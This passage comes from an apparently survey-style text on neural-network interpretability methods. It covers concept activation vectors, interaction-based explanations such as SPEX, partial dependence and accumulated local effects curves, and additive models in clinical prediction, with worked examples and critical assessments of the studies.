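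A vector can also pick up a second concept that often accompanies the first. Nicolson and colleagues call this entanglement. In one version of Elements, triangles were the only shapes that could be red. They trained a network to recognise striped triangles, for which colour was irrelevant. It detected the striped triangles in all 2,374 test images that contained them, so it probably ignored colour. Yet "red" got a high TCAV score, because the vector for red pointed partly towards triangles. *ICON decomposition* (2026) argues that concept scores in general have the same problem, and that they can shift substantially after small changes to the example pictures.

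The third problem is that a vector can depend on where the concept appears in the examples. If the striped things are all on the left, the vector may represent "stripes on the left". For convolutional networks, a user can check this by arranging the vector's entries in the layer's grid and measuring the vector's length at each position. Large differences between positions mean that the vector depends on location. This dependence can also be useful, because a user can build separate vectors for the left and the right to test whether the network treats the two sides differently.

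Nicolson and colleagues recommend computing vectors at several layers, checking that the similarities between related concepts make sense, and mapping how each vector depends on location. They demonstrated these checks on a network that recognises melanoma, using skin features labelled by experts. With random pictures as the counterexamples, the linear classifiers were only 50–65% accurate, not much better than chance. Using pictures that lacked the feature raised accuracy to 60–75%. But the vectors for opposite features, such as regular and irregular blood vessels, were then often more similar to each other than to any other vector, probably because both had been trained against the same counterexamples.

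The team concluded that neither set of vectors could give meaningful TCAV scores for the medical concepts. A doctor who saw only the scores would still have had good reason to believe them, because many agreed across layers and matched medical expectations, with irregular features raising the score for cancer.

### Showing both what and where

A TCAV score describes a class, so it does not show where a concept appears in one scan. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, tried to show both which concept a model uses and where it appears in an image. They started from an existing method that passes the class score backwards through the network and divides each unit's share among the units that fed into it, in proportion to their contributions. Concept relevance propagation blocks this flow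 at one layer except through a single chosen filter, which produces a heat map for that filter alone. Next to the heat map, the user sees other images in which the same filter contributed most to a prediction, and has to work out what they have in common.

In a photograph of a northern flicker, a woodpecker, an ordinary map marked the head. The separate maps marked a red spot, black eyes and dotted plumage, and the dots contributed most.

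Because this approach doesn't require people to supply the concepts, it can reveal ones that nobody suspected. In a network trained on ImageNet, Achtibat and colleagues found a filter that responded to thin white writing. The network used it to recognise safes, whistles, mops and other objects whose photographs often carried watermarks. It also used the filter legitimately, to detect spiders' webs and a puma's whiskers, so deleting the filter might have harmed the network's performance.

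To test the explanations on people, the team trained two classifiers, one of which learned to rely on a thick black border around the image. For each type of explanation, 25 participants recruited online judged whether the border had influenced a prediction. Guessing would give 50% in both columns.

| Explanation | Correct when the border mattered | Correct when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Concept relevance propagation | 89.1% | 72.6% |
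| Grad-CAM | 74.9% | 52.6% |
| Integrated gradients | 53.7% | 49.7% |

The people who saw integrated gradients did worst and were the most confident. Those who saw concept relevance propagation did best but rated their explanations the least clear. They knew which flaw to look for, and finding an unknown one would be harder.

*FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) builds the concepts into the model itself. It inserts a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a few active features, and the model predicts from those features alone. The model's other layers are built so that, for any given input, their output is an exact weighted sum of what went in. The concepts' contributions therefore add up to the class score, and the pixels' contributions add up to each concept's activation. In one picture of a school bus, the colour yellow supplied 4.3% of the score.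 When the model misclassified a basketball game as volleyball, balls, jerseys and bare limbs had contributed to the scores for both sports.

This precision reduced accuracy on ImageNet by less than three percentage points, but only networks of this special type offer it. The concepts also have no names. When the team used an existing tool to label them, it identified "balls" and "jerseys" but labeled the limbs "flexible".

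In FaCT's user study, 38 volunteers saw the ten images that most activated each concept and rated how interpretable the concept was on a five-point scale. They rated FaCT's concepts well above the individual channels of a similar network. For each concept, some groups also saw heat maps and others didn't. The maps raised ratings by about half a point for concepts from early layers, which tend to be simple patterns such as curves. That may overstate the benefit, because the published comparison covers concepts that had averaged 2.5 or less without maps, and some of those ratings would have been low by chance. The ratings also measure only whether people thought they saw a meaning, which may not have been the right one.

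*ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) chooses and names concepts automatically. A language model lists visual attributes for each class, such as "yellow beak" for a hornbill, and a second model finds and cuts out the matching regions in photographs. ConEx keeps the attributes that appear often enough, 3,602 of them for ImageNet. Each concept's vector is the difference between the average activation for 100 regions that show the concept and the average for 100 that show other concepts. ConEx then maps where the concept appears in an image, blanks out that region and measures how far the class probability falls. An earlier method, Visual-TCAV, makes similar maps but needs the user to supply the examples.

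ConEx's main user study tested whether 58 participants could recognise the concepts. Each person saw an image with one concept highlighted and picked the matching concept from five candidates belonging to the same class. They were right 72.1% of the time with ConEx, compared with 58.5% and 34.3% for two earlier methods that also find concepts automatically. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. The study covered only five ImageNet classes and did not test whether people could predict the model's behaviour.

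ConEx's maps work only for convolutional networks, though its vectors can also describe whole classes in image transformers. A more serious limitation for auditing is that its concepts come from a language model, which lists what a safe ought to look like and would be unlikely to include a watermark. Achtibat and colleagues found that kind of concept by starting from the network's own filters.

### Searching for concepts without being fooled by chance

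Starting from the network creates a statistical problem, because a layer may contain hundreds of units and some will look relevant to a prediction by luck. *Localizing Predictive Concepts Encoded in Neural Representations via Hierarchical Testing* (2026) offers a way to limit such errors. It groups a layer's units into a tree, with similar units close together. It then uses fresh data to test whether a group carries information about the correct answer that the rest of the layer lacks. It tests the whole layer first, and tests smaller groups only inside a group that has passed.

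The test is stricter for smaller groups of units. In a layer of 32 units with a 5% error limit, the whole layer is tested at the 5% level and a single unit at 5%/32, or about 0.16%. This keeps the chance of any false discovery in the layer at or below 5%, if the individual tests are valid.

In simulations with 32 units, the procedure stayed close to that limit. Picking the units with the highest relevance scores almost always included at least one wrong unit. The tree was particularly helpful when two units carried nearly the same information, because the pair could pass together when there was too little data for either to pass alone.

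The researchers then applied the procedure to a network that predicts which stretches of zebrafish DNA are active in 12 types of cell. The procedure selected 112 of 352 units, many of which responded to known DNA patterns that regulatory proteins bind to. The error guarantee covers the selection of units but not the names people later give them. A selected unit also does not necessarily represent a cause, since the pattern it detects may merely accompany whatever makes the DNA active.

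### Concept directions in language models

Researchers use the same kind of direction in language models, mostly to detect whether a concept is present in a text or to steer the model by changing its activations so that its writing expresses the concept.

The simplest recipe, difference-in-means, averages the activations for texts that express the concept, averages those for other texts, and subtracts:

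w = mean(h⁺) − mean(h⁻)

To detect a concept with vector w, one computes h · w for each token's activation h and takes the highest value in the text. To steer the model, one replaces each h with h + αw, where α sets the strength. A linear probe's direction comes from training a classifier, as in TCAV. A learned steering vector is adjusted until adding it makes the desired texts more probable.

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared these techniques on two small open models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, using sets of 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, and 144 training texts per concept. The detection test included deliberately difficult cases in which a related word appeared in a different sense. For steering, another language model gave each response three grades from 0 to 2, for expressing the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The overall grade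 was the harmonic mean of the three, so grades of 2, 1 and 2 gave 1.5, and a zero on any of them made the overall grade zero.

Difference-in-means was among the best methods for detection. For steering, telling the model in the prompt to include the concept worked best, and fine-tuning came second. Only a new method by the same team, which trains one direction for both detection and steering, came close to these two. Features from sparse autoencoders did poorly on both tests.

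In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue that the comparison was unfair to sparse autoencoders. The two researchers picked features by checking which ones were active on forum posts with a given tag, such as "baseball", instead of using labels written by a language model. These features steered almost as well as a form of fine-tuning that takes little compute, though still less well than prompting. Part of the gain may have come from tuning the steering strength separately for each feature, which Wu and colleagues had not done.

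If steering controls a model less well than a prompt does, that matters less to someone who wants an explanation than to someone who wants control, because a successful prompt doesn't show where the model represents baseball. But a probe can find information in the activations that the model never uses, so detecting a concept is only weak evidence about behaviour. *ICON decomposition* notes that researchers introduced concept activation vectors partly to address this problem. Steering is a more direct test, because a researcher changes the activations and observes the result. If strengthening a feature labelled "baseball" makes the model write about baseball, that is some evidence for the label, although the model may not have used that feature in the answer the user wanted explained.

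## What does a hierarchy of feature importances tell a user?

In the earlier example of "not very good", a heat map has only one number per word to show how "not" reverses "very good". Suppose a network that judges film reviews scores "very good" at +3 and "not" at −0.5, but the whole phrase at −2. The separate scores add up to 2.5, so the interaction between "not" and "very good" is −2 − 2.5 = −4.5. A heat map has to assign that −4.5 to individual words. If it all goes to "not", the user may think the network always treats "not" as strongly negative. If it is split among the three words, "good" may look like criticism. A tree can show +3 at the node for "very good" and −2 at the node above it.

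### Scoring a group of words

Building such a tree requires a score for any group of features. *Hierarchical Interpretations for Neural Network Predictions* (Singh, Murdoch and Yu, 2018) used a method called contextual decomposition to get these scores. Murdoch, Yu and a colleague had designed the method for LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one word at a time. The 2018 paper extended it to image classifiers.

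The method splits the network's score g(x) into two parts:

g(x) = β(x) + γ(x)

β is the contribution of the chosen group, such as "very good", and γ is everything else. The split starts at the input, where the group's features go into β and the others into γ. Each layer then updates both parts by a fixed rule, so that they always add up to the layer's true output.

A linear layer multiplies its input by weights W and adds a constant b, called the bias. The weights apply to β and γ separately. The bias belongs to neither, so the method divides it in proportion to the size of the two results:

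β_new = Wβ + b × |Wβ| / (|Wβ| + |Wγ|)

γ_new = Wγ + b × |Wγ| / (|Wβ| + |Wγ|)

For a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, the rule gives the group whatever it would have produced alone, and γ gets the remainder:

β_new = ReLU(β)

γ_new = ReLU(β + γ) − ReLU(β)

If a unit has Wβ = 3, Wγ = −1 and a bias of 0.4, the group gets three quarters of the bias, so β = 3.3 and γ = −0.9. ReLU leaves both unchanged because β and β + γ, which is 2.4, are both positive.

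If Wγ is −5 instead, the linear rule gives β = 3.15 and γ = −4.75. The sum is negative, so the unit outputs zero. The ReLU rule still assigns the group 3.15 and sets γ to −3.15 to cancel it. This is how "very good" can keep a high score inside a phrase that the network classifies as negative. The score is partly a convention, because another rule whose parts also summed to the unit's output would give different scores. Singh and colleagues changed their rules for the bias and for ReLU after an earlier version worked poorly on large image classifiers.

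### Building the tree

The number of possible groups is too large for a user to look through, so the 2018 work added a search procedure, agglomerative contextual decomposition (ACD). It starts by scoring every word alone and selects the word with the highest score, along with any others close to it. It then extends each selected group by one neighbouring word and ranks these candidates by how much the extension changes the score:

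score of the extended group − score of the original group

The procedure adds the best candidates to the tree and repeats until the tree includes every word. For photographs, it starts from small square patches and adds neighbouring patches.

Singh and colleagues call this difference an interaction score, but it also includes the new word's separate effect. In the example above, adding "not" to "very good" changes the score by −5, but only −4.5 of that is interaction. A word with a large effect of its own can therefore join a phrase early without interacting with it. The tree shows which phrases the network scores highly, and a user can find the interactions by comparing the nodes.

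One tree showed where a network had gone wrong on a film review. The network correctly scored "a great ensemble cast" as positive and a longer phrase, about the cast failing to lift the film "out of the ordinary", as negative. It made its mistake only when the two phrases were joined, scoring the combination as positive. A heat map would have shown a mixture of positive and negative words without locating the error. In another example, an image classifier recognised a hockey puck partly by the player's skates. "Puck" stood out from the other leading classes only after the patches on the puck and on a skate had merged.

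Singh and colleagues also averaged phrase scores over many reviews to list the most positive and negative phrases of each length, which turns local trees into a rough global explanation. In their small study, the trees helped graduate students most with photographs.

They also tested whether trees for handwritten digits stayed the same after slight changes to the image meant to fool the network. The order in which pixels joined the tree had a correlation of 0.59 to 0.76 between the original and altered images, compared with 0.13 to 0.26 for trees built with occlusion scores. They took this as evidence that the trees capture fundamental features of an image, but it is weak evidence of faithfulness. If a small alteration changes the network's answer, a faithful explanation of the new answer should show what made the difference.

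### Other hierarchies

HEDGE, which Chen, Zheng and Ji introduced in 2020 for text classifiers, works from the top down, starting with the whole text and repeatedly splitting a phrase in two where the parts interact most weakly, until only single words remain. It uses only the model's outputs, so it requires no rules for individual layers.

MAHE, which Tsang and colleagues proposed in 2018, also works on any model, but its hierarchy is a series of increasingly detailed approximations instead of a tree of phrases. The first level is a weighted sum of single features, and later levels add interactions between them.

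Owen values adapt Shapley values to grouped features. They average a feature's contribution only over the orders in which the members of each group are added consecutively. If "very" and "good" form a group in "not very good", the average uses four of the six possible orders, leaving out the two that put "not" between them. The result depends on the grouping, which the user or a clustering algorithm has to supply.

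### What the tree costs

A 20-word sentence has 1,048,575 possible groups of words but only 210 unbroken phrases. ACD and HEDGE keep computation manageable by considering only unbroken phrases, so they can miss combinations of distant words. If the first and last words of a paragraph interact, they first appear together at the top of the tree, along with every word in between.

Contextual decomposition also needs a rule for every type of layer, and researchers had to extend it again for transformers. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (Sanchez and Yu, 2026) describes how a team applied this version, CD-T, to a model that grades prostate cancer from pathology reports. The team used CD-T to identify a set of attention heads, the units that carry out attention, and then extracted the words those heads weighted most. Urologists found relevant diagnostic criteria among the words,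 and the output helped them tell better models from worse ones. But Sanchez and Yu saw no clear evidence that doctors could connect a set of attention heads to clinical reasoning.

### Finding interactions in long texts

Newer methods drop the requirement that words be neighbours. They hide different combinations of words and record the model's score each time. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, use the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". Suppose the score for positive sentiment is 2 with every word visible, −2 with "never" hidden, −1 with "fails" hidden and 1 with both hidden. The interaction between the two words is then

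2 − (−2) − (−1) + 1 = 6

The Shapley values in this example are 1 for "never" and 0 for "fails". Someone who saw only those two numbers would conclude that "fails" was irrelevant, although hiding it turns the review negative.

For n words there are 2ⁿ ways to hide some of them. SPEX (Spectral Explainer) describes the model's score for any set S of visible words as a sum over sets T:

f(S) = Σ_T (−1)^|S∩T| F(T)

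Here |S∩T| is the number of visible words in T, and F(T) is a coefficient for the combination T. In the example, the coefficient for "never" and "fails" together is 6/4 = 1.5. Calculating every coefficient would take 2ⁿ runs of the model. SPEX instead assumes that only a few coefficients are large and that each of these involves only a few words.

SPEX chooses which words to hide so that the coefficients are grouped into a few hundred sums. If a sum contains just one large coefficient, SPEX can work out which combination of words it belongs to. It repeats the runs with certain words switched between visible and hidden, which flips the coefficient's sign whenever an odd number of the switched words are in that combination. The pattern of flips identifies the combination. The small coefficients disturb this pattern, so SPEX designs the switches with an error-correcting code, like those used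 to recover messages from noisy radio signals. It then subtracts the coefficient it has found from the other sums and looks for more.

Kang and colleagues measured faithfulness by how well the explanation predicted the model's score when they hid random words:

R² = 1 − (squared error of the explanation) / (squared error of always guessing the average)

The table compares SPEX with the best method that gives each feature a single number. A perfect explanation scores 1, and one no better than guessing the average scores 0. The film reviews went to a small classifier, and the questions went to a language model with three billion parameters.

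| Task | Input length | Model runs for SPEX | R², SPEX | R², best single-feature method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 32–63 words | 22,000–28,000 | 0.93 | 0.68 |
| Film reviews | 128–255 words | 31,000–35,000 | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Film reviews | 1,024–2,047 words | about 43,000 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| Questions about a passage | 512–1,023 words | 39,000–43,000 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Questions across several articles | 64–127 sentences | 28,000–31,000 | 0.63 | 0.53 |

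The number of runs grows slowly with input length, but 43,000 runs to explain one prediction is impractical for a large model. The advantage over single-feature scores also shrinks for the longest reviews. Random hiding removes about half the words on average, so a high R² shows that the explanation predicts the model's output on badly damaged text. It may predict the output less well for a sensible rewording.

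*Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* (Butler, Kang and colleagues, 2026) includes one example that tests explanations by rewording the prompt. GPT-4o mini, a 2024 model, answered wrongly 92% of the time on a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the five people, so there is no reason to pull the lever. SHAP attributed the errors to the two occurrences of "trolley", while SPEX found a strong interaction among "pulling", "lever" and both occurrences of "trolley". Replacing "trolley" with words like "tram" made little difference, but replacing all four words with synonyms cut the failure rate almost to zero. The model had probably learned the standard puzzle and answered that instead. The rewording is good evidence for the interaction, though this is only one hand-picked case.

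### Fewer runs of the model

Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, found that important interactions in language models are usually nested. If three words matter together, pairs of those words tend to matter too. On film reviews and captioned images, they took the strongest interactions and removed one feature at a time from each. More than 80% of the resulting smaller sets were also among the strongest.

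ProxySPEX uses this pattern to reduce the number of times it must run the model. It hides random sets of words, records the model's scores and trains a stand-in model to predict them. The stand-in is a sum of many small decision trees, which learn nested interactions well. ProxySPEX then extracts the coefficients from the stand-in and keeps the largest. About 200 were enough to preserve the stand-in's faithfulness.

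It matched SPEX with about a tenth of the runs. On four datasets, including reviews of 256 to 512 words, it was roughly 15% to 25% more faithful than a weighted sum of single features. However, the stand-in can miss an interaction whose smaller parts have no effect by themselves.

*Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) introduced ProxySHAP, a successor that also trains a stand-in but calculates Shapley interactions from it exactly and much faster. In tests on 54 datasets of tables, text, images and graphs, it had lower error than ProxySPEX, often by orders of magnitude, and scaled to more than 1,000 features. This error is the distance from the true Shapley interactions, so it isn't directly comparable with the R² scores in the table. In one example, ProxySHAP used 2,048 runs to explain how a model matched an image to a caption.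 An optional correction for the stand-in's mistakes helped mainly when there were fewer than 30 features, and could make the estimates worse when there were more.

Other researchers have also found that a few interactions account for most of a language model's behaviour on masked text. In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026), the strongest 3% to 5% of interactions nearly reproduced the models' outputs for every way of masking the input. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026) reports a similar concentration in about a dozen models and lists conditions under which to expect it, such as the absence of interactions among very many words. Even so, for a ten-word sentence, 3% of the possible word combinations is about 30 items, which is a lot for a user to read.

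Individual scores may be enough for a user who only wants to know which parts of a model matter, and they can avoid the extra runs needed to measure interactions. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a search for the attention heads that a language model with eight billion parameters needs for arithmetic problems. Scoring heads individually, with 300 runs across all 1,024 heads, worked about as well as using ProxySPEX with 500 runs on 96 heads. But ProxySPEX had only a tenth of the runs that its inventors had used for similar searches, so the comparison doesn't show which method is better in general.

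### A tree, a list or a sentence

The newer methods mostly give users a list of word combinations with a score for each, or a picture in which coloured marks link the words or image patches that act together. For the longest film reviews, SPEX returned about 80 coefficients on average. ProxySPEX relies on nested interactions and decision trees, but doesn't show users the trees. A list can include combinations of distant words, which a tree of phrases cannot isolate, but it doesn't show how the score builds up from words to phrases to the whole text.

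The inventors of these methods admit that the lists are hard to use. Kang and colleagues warn that reading through interactions by hand can be slow, and the ProxySPEX team considers interactions harder to understand than single scores. Yu, who helped develop both ACD and SPEX, judged with Sanchez in November 2026 that SPEX had not yet addressed whether different readers would understand its output in the same way. In one test, its interactions largely matched the sentences that people marked as necessary to answer a question. But those people did not mark how the sentences combined, so the match could not confirm that SPEX had combined them correctly.

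Some methods for language models use a hierarchy mainly to narrow the search. They score whole paragraphs first and then the sentences or words within them, without calculating interactions. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), a second language model takes the most important sentences and phrases from such a method and writes one sentence about what the first model appears to rely on. It is instructed not to add facts or mention scores. This sentence is much easier to read than a tree or a list of 80 coefficients, but the second model receives only the important pieces, without information about whether one reversed the effect of another.

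## What does an importance curve tell a user?

Saliency maps, trees and lists of word combinations mostly explain one prediction at a time. A hospital that wants to know how its model uses age would have to compare many such explanations. An importance curve shows the whole pattern in one plot. But the "effect" it plots has several definitions, and two of them can produce a flat line and a steep curve for the same model.

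### From one case to the average

The simplest curve concerns a single case. One takes a patient's record, changes her age, leaves everything else alone and plots the model's prediction at each age. Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, called this an individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve:

ICE_i(z) = f(z, r_i)

Here f is the model, z is the value given to the feature, and r_i is the rest of case i's record. The average of the ICE curves for all n cases is the partial dependence curve, which Jerome Friedman introduced in 2001:

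PD(z) = (1/n) Σ_i f(z, r_i)

It shows what the model would predict on average if every case had the value z and nothing else about the cases changed.

A partial dependence curve can hide opposite effects because it averages the ICE curves. In the toy model 2a + ab from earlier sections, the ICE curve for a is a straight line with slope 2 + b. If b is 1 in half the cases and −5 in the other half, the slopes are 3 and −3, and the partial dependence curve is flat. Someone who saw only that curve would conclude that a doesn't matter.

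Goldstein and colleagues found something similar in a model of house prices around Boston. The partial dependence curve for the age of the homes was nearly flat, but the ICE curves showed that predicted prices tended to rise with age in areas where homes had many rooms and to fall where they had few. If a feature has no interactions with the others, its ICE curves are all parallel, so curves that cross or spread apart indicate an interaction.

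### When features move together

Both kinds of curve, like SHAP, can require predictions for impossible cases. If a car insurer's model uses age and driving experience, calculating partial dependence at age 20 means setting everyone's age to 20, even for people who have been driving for 40 years. The model's predictions for such drivers may be nonsense.

One alternative is to average the predictions only for cases that really have the value z. This is the conditional expectation:

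M(z) = E[f(X) | X_j = z]

A conditional curve leaves out drivers who could not exist, but it mixes a feature's effect with the effects of correlated features. If a model used driving experience but not age, the conditional curve for age would still slope, because older drivers have more experience.

Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, proposed accumulated local effects (ALE) to avoid both problems. One divides the feature's range into short intervals. For each case in an interval, one runs the model with the feature at the upper end and again at the lower end, keeping the rest of the record, and takes the difference. One then averages the differences within each interval and adds up the averages from left to right. For a smooth model this amounts to

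ALE(z) = ∫ E[∂f/∂x_j | X_j = t] dt − constant

where t runs from the bottom of the feature's range up to z, and the constant makes the curve's average zero. Each case moves only a short distance, so it stays realistic, and taking differences within a case cancels the separate effects of the other features.

The three averages give different answers for the model f = x₁x₂ when x₂ always equals x₁ and the values are symmetric about zero. Partial dependence sets x₁ to z and leaves x₂ unchanged, so the average of z × x₂ is zero because x₂ averages zero. The conditional expectation uses only cases where x₁ is z. In those cases x₂ is also z, so the result is z². For ALE, the slope of f with respect to x₁ is x₂, which equals t when x₁ = t. Integrating t from 0 to z gives z²/2.

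| Curve for x₁ | Result | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Partial dependence | 0 | What would the model predict on average if every case had x₁ = z and kept its own x₂? |
| Conditional expectation | z² | What does the model predict on average for cases that really have x₁ = z? |
| Accumulated local effects | ½z² + constant | How far do small, realistic changes in x₁ alone move the prediction on the way to z? |

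The model's output on these cases is z². The ALE curves for x₁ and x₂ add up to this, apart from a constant, while the conditional curves add up to 2z² because they count the joint effect twice. The partial dependence curves add up to zero, though they still correctly show what partial dependence is defined to measure. Apley discusses a similar example with normally distributed features. The ALE curve printed in the preprint for that example is twice as large as the preprint's own definition gives. He considers the choice between the curves largely academic in such a case, because nobody should read single-feature curves alone when the interaction is this strong.

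In his experiments, the practical danger came from the impossible cases. He generated 200 points with two closely correlated features, trained a neural network on them, and repeated this 50 times. The ALE curves were close to the true effects every time, while many of the partial dependence curves were too inaccurate to be useful. But on census data for 30,162 people, the two methods gave nearly identical curves, and the main difference was speed. An ALE curve took about nine seconds and a partial dependence curve about nine minutes.

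Partial dependence remains widely used, as Wettenstein, Nadel and Boker (2026) note in *WOODELF++*, which presents a much faster way to calculate it for models made of decision trees. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2024), in *Why You Should Not Trust Interpretations in Machine Learning*, cite Grömping's argument that it is conceptually sounder than either alternative. If a model multiplies a function of one feature by a function of the others, partial dependence recovers the shape of the first function even when the features are correlated. The exception is when the second function averages zero, as it does in the example above.

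Selbæk and Hammer (2026) proved in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* that when features are independent, the sum of the partial dependence curves is the best approximation of a model by single-feature curves. That guarantee fails when features are correlated. On 13 real datasets, curves made by averaging SHAP values at each level of a feature gave better approximations.

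*Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare*, a 2026 guide for clinical researchers, advises against partial dependence when features are highly correlated, and correlation is common in medicine. One way to check a partial dependence curve is to draw the conditional curve beside it. For a model of bicycle rentals, *GRANITE* (2026) reports that the two curves tended to differ at extreme values of the weather features. Splitting the data into regions and drawing separate curves for each greatly reduced the difference.

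### A curve from inside a forest

These curves use only the model's inputs and outputs. *Disentangled Attribution Curves for Interpreting Random Forests and Boosted Trees* (Devlin, Singh and colleagues, 2019) instead uses the model's structure. A decision tree applies a series of tests to a case, such as whether the patient is over 60, until the case reaches an endpoint called a leaf. The tree then predicts the average outcome of the training cases in that leaf. A random forest averages the predictions of many trees.

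To build a disentangled attribution curve (DAC) for age, one starts with a single leaf L and uses only the questions about age on the path to it. From the training cases that satisfy those questions, one keeps those whose age is within one standard deviation of the average age in the leaf. The leaf's value, v_L, is the average outcome of these cases.

For example, suppose a path tests whether age is at least 60 and whether blood pressure is at least 140. If the ages in the leaf have an average of 70 and a standard deviation of 6, the age curve uses all patients aged 64 to 76, whatever their blood pressure. If 30% of them died, the leaf contributes 0.30 to the curve between those ages.

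The curve for the whole tree at age z is a weighted average over the leaves whose age range includes z:

DAC_tree(z) = Σ_L n_L v_L / Σ_L n_L

The weight n_L is the size of the leaf's region, which keeps small leaves from having too much influence. If the leaf above has 200 cases and another leaf covering age 74 has 100 cases and a value of 0.50, the curve at 74 is (200 × 0.30 + 100 × 0.50)/300, or about 0.37. The forest's curve is the average of its trees' curves. In AdaBoost, another method that combines trees, the average uses the weight the model gives each tree.

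The same steps work for two features at once and produce a heat map. In a forest that predicted hourly bicycle rentals, the curve for time of day peaked at the morning and evening commutes. The heat map for time and holidays showed that the peak moved to midday on holidays.

### Two tests of DAC

Devlin and colleagues first tested whether the curves contained useful information. They trained a forest on each of ten datasets, picked the forest's most important feature and calculated the DAC for it. They then added the curve's value as an extra feature to a logistic regression, a simple model that can only use weighted sums. The regression's accuracy on new cases rose by 3.9 to 23 percentage points. On data about liver disorders, it rose from 69.0% to 78.2%, compared with 75.9% for the forest. On tic-tac-toe boards, it rose from 65.0% to 72.1%, far below the forest's 95.0%.

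However, these datasets were chosen because forests already beat logistic regression on them by at least 5%. The forests had therefore probably found patterns that a weighted sum could not express, which left room for a curve to help. The test also didn't include a partial dependence curve as the extra feature, so the gain may come from adding any reasonable curve. Finally, the test measures how well the curve predicts outcomes, not how well it describes the forest.

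The second test used simulated data from ten known formulas. For each feature, the team measured the squared distance of the DAC and partial dependence curves from a conditional expectation curve calculated on 15 million new points. Lower distances are better, and only distances in the same row are comparable.

| Model and features | DAC | Partial dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest, independent | 0.78 | 1.04 |
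| Random forest, correlated | 0.33 | 0.48 |
| Random forest, highly correlated | 0.55 | 1.46 |
| AdaBoost, independent | 1.14 | 13.69 |
| AdaBoost, correlated | 1.30 | 21.30 |
| AdaBoost, highly correlated | 2.57 | 12.90 |

DAC came closer to the conditional expectation in every row, but the paper gives a reason to doubt this measure. It argues that DAC is more faithful to a model than the conditional expectation is, because the conditional expectation gives importance to both of two correlated features even when the model relies on only one. By that reasoning, the measure would penalize even a perfectly faithful curve in the rows with correlated features. DAC also has a built-in advantage because it averages real cases with similar values of the feature, much as one would to calculate a conditional expectation.

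Correlation can't explain the large gap for AdaBoost in the rows with independent features, because independence makes a model's partial dependence and its conditional expectation the same curve. One possible reason for the gap is that DAC averages the outcomes recorded in the training data, while partial dependence averages the model's predictions. If AdaBoost fitted the data badly, DAC could come closer to the truth about the data while misdescribing the model. The simulations are decent evidence that DAC recovers patterns in data, but weak evidence that it explains a model better than partial dependence does.

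### When the curve is the model

An additive model, such as the pneumonia model from the first section, consists of curves, so the curves show the model itself rather than an approximation of it. Each prediction is the sum of a constant and the height of each curve at the patient's value. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) measured the heights in log-odds, where the average risk of death of about 10% corresponds to −2.2. Being 86 years old added about 0.35, and a temperature above 41.5°C added at least 1. A patient with both and otherwise average scores would have a total of about −0.85, which converts to a 30% risk.

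Allen and colleagues point out that a post hoc explanation can misrepresent a model, which an additive model's own curves cannot do. If none of the additive model's terms involve two features, partial dependence and ALE both recover these curves exactly, apart from a constant.

The asthma curve shows why users need to see what a model has learned. In the 1990s, researchers trained several kinds of model to decide which pneumonia patients to admit to hospital, and neural networks were the most accurate. A less accurate system of readable rules had learned that asthma lowers the risk of death, and the researchers assumed that the networks had learned it too. They could have corrected that error, but they had no way to find others like it in the networks, so they chose logistic regression for patients instead.

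Caruana and colleagues could fix the asthma pattern in the additive model by deleting or redrawing the curve. They also found that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain appeared to lower the risk, probably because these patients, too, had received prompt or aggressive care. The additive model was at least as accurate as a less readable random forest. It ranked a patient who died above one who survived 85.7% of the time, compared with 84.6% for the random forest.

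Whether such a curve needs fixing depends on its use. In his 2022 talk *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana said the original model was good for health insurers but needed repair before being used for treatment decisions. An insurer wants to know who is likely to die given the usual care, whereas a doctor is deciding what care to give.

Researchers have found similar problems in newer models. *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025) describes a model that predicts prostate cancer survival, trained on 68,345 patients. Predicted survival should fall steadily as the tumour's stage and two other clinical measures get worse, but the model's partial dependence curves went up and down. A version constrained to follow the medically expected directions was just as accurate.

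An additive model's curves can still mislead. The pneumonia model's curve for heart rate crossed the range from 40 to 120 beats a minute, but the data contained no patients there, because staff had recorded normal heart rates as zero. *SeqMaestro* (2026), which fits additive models to genetic sequences, guards against this by drawing a histogram under each curve to show how many training examples support it. The curves also depend on the fitting algorithm. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (2020) fitted additive models to the same hospital data with nine algorithms, and some of the curves differed considerably.

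Adding terms for pairs of features, as the pneumonia model does, creates another ambiguity. The product x₁x₂ equals x₁ + x₁(x₂ − 1), so the same model can be written with no separate curve for x₁ or with a rising line for it. *Interpretable Survival Analysis for Heart Failure Risk Prediction* (2023) describes a procedure called purification, which removes this ambiguity by moving as much of the effect as possible into the single-feature curves.

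### What curves cannot show

A line can show the effect of one feature and a heat map can show the effect of two, but the effect of three or more is difficult to draw. Even pairs quickly become too numerous. The pneumonia data has 46 features and therefore 1,035 pairs, of which the model included ten. When the prediction depends on whether exactly one of two conditions holds, both single-feature curves can be flat, so only the heat map shows the effect.

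Caruana and colleagues also built a model with 3,956 features to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. Nobody could study that many curves, so for a given patient they showed only the six that added most to the risk and marked the patient's position on each. An additive model's global curves can thus also provide a local explanation.

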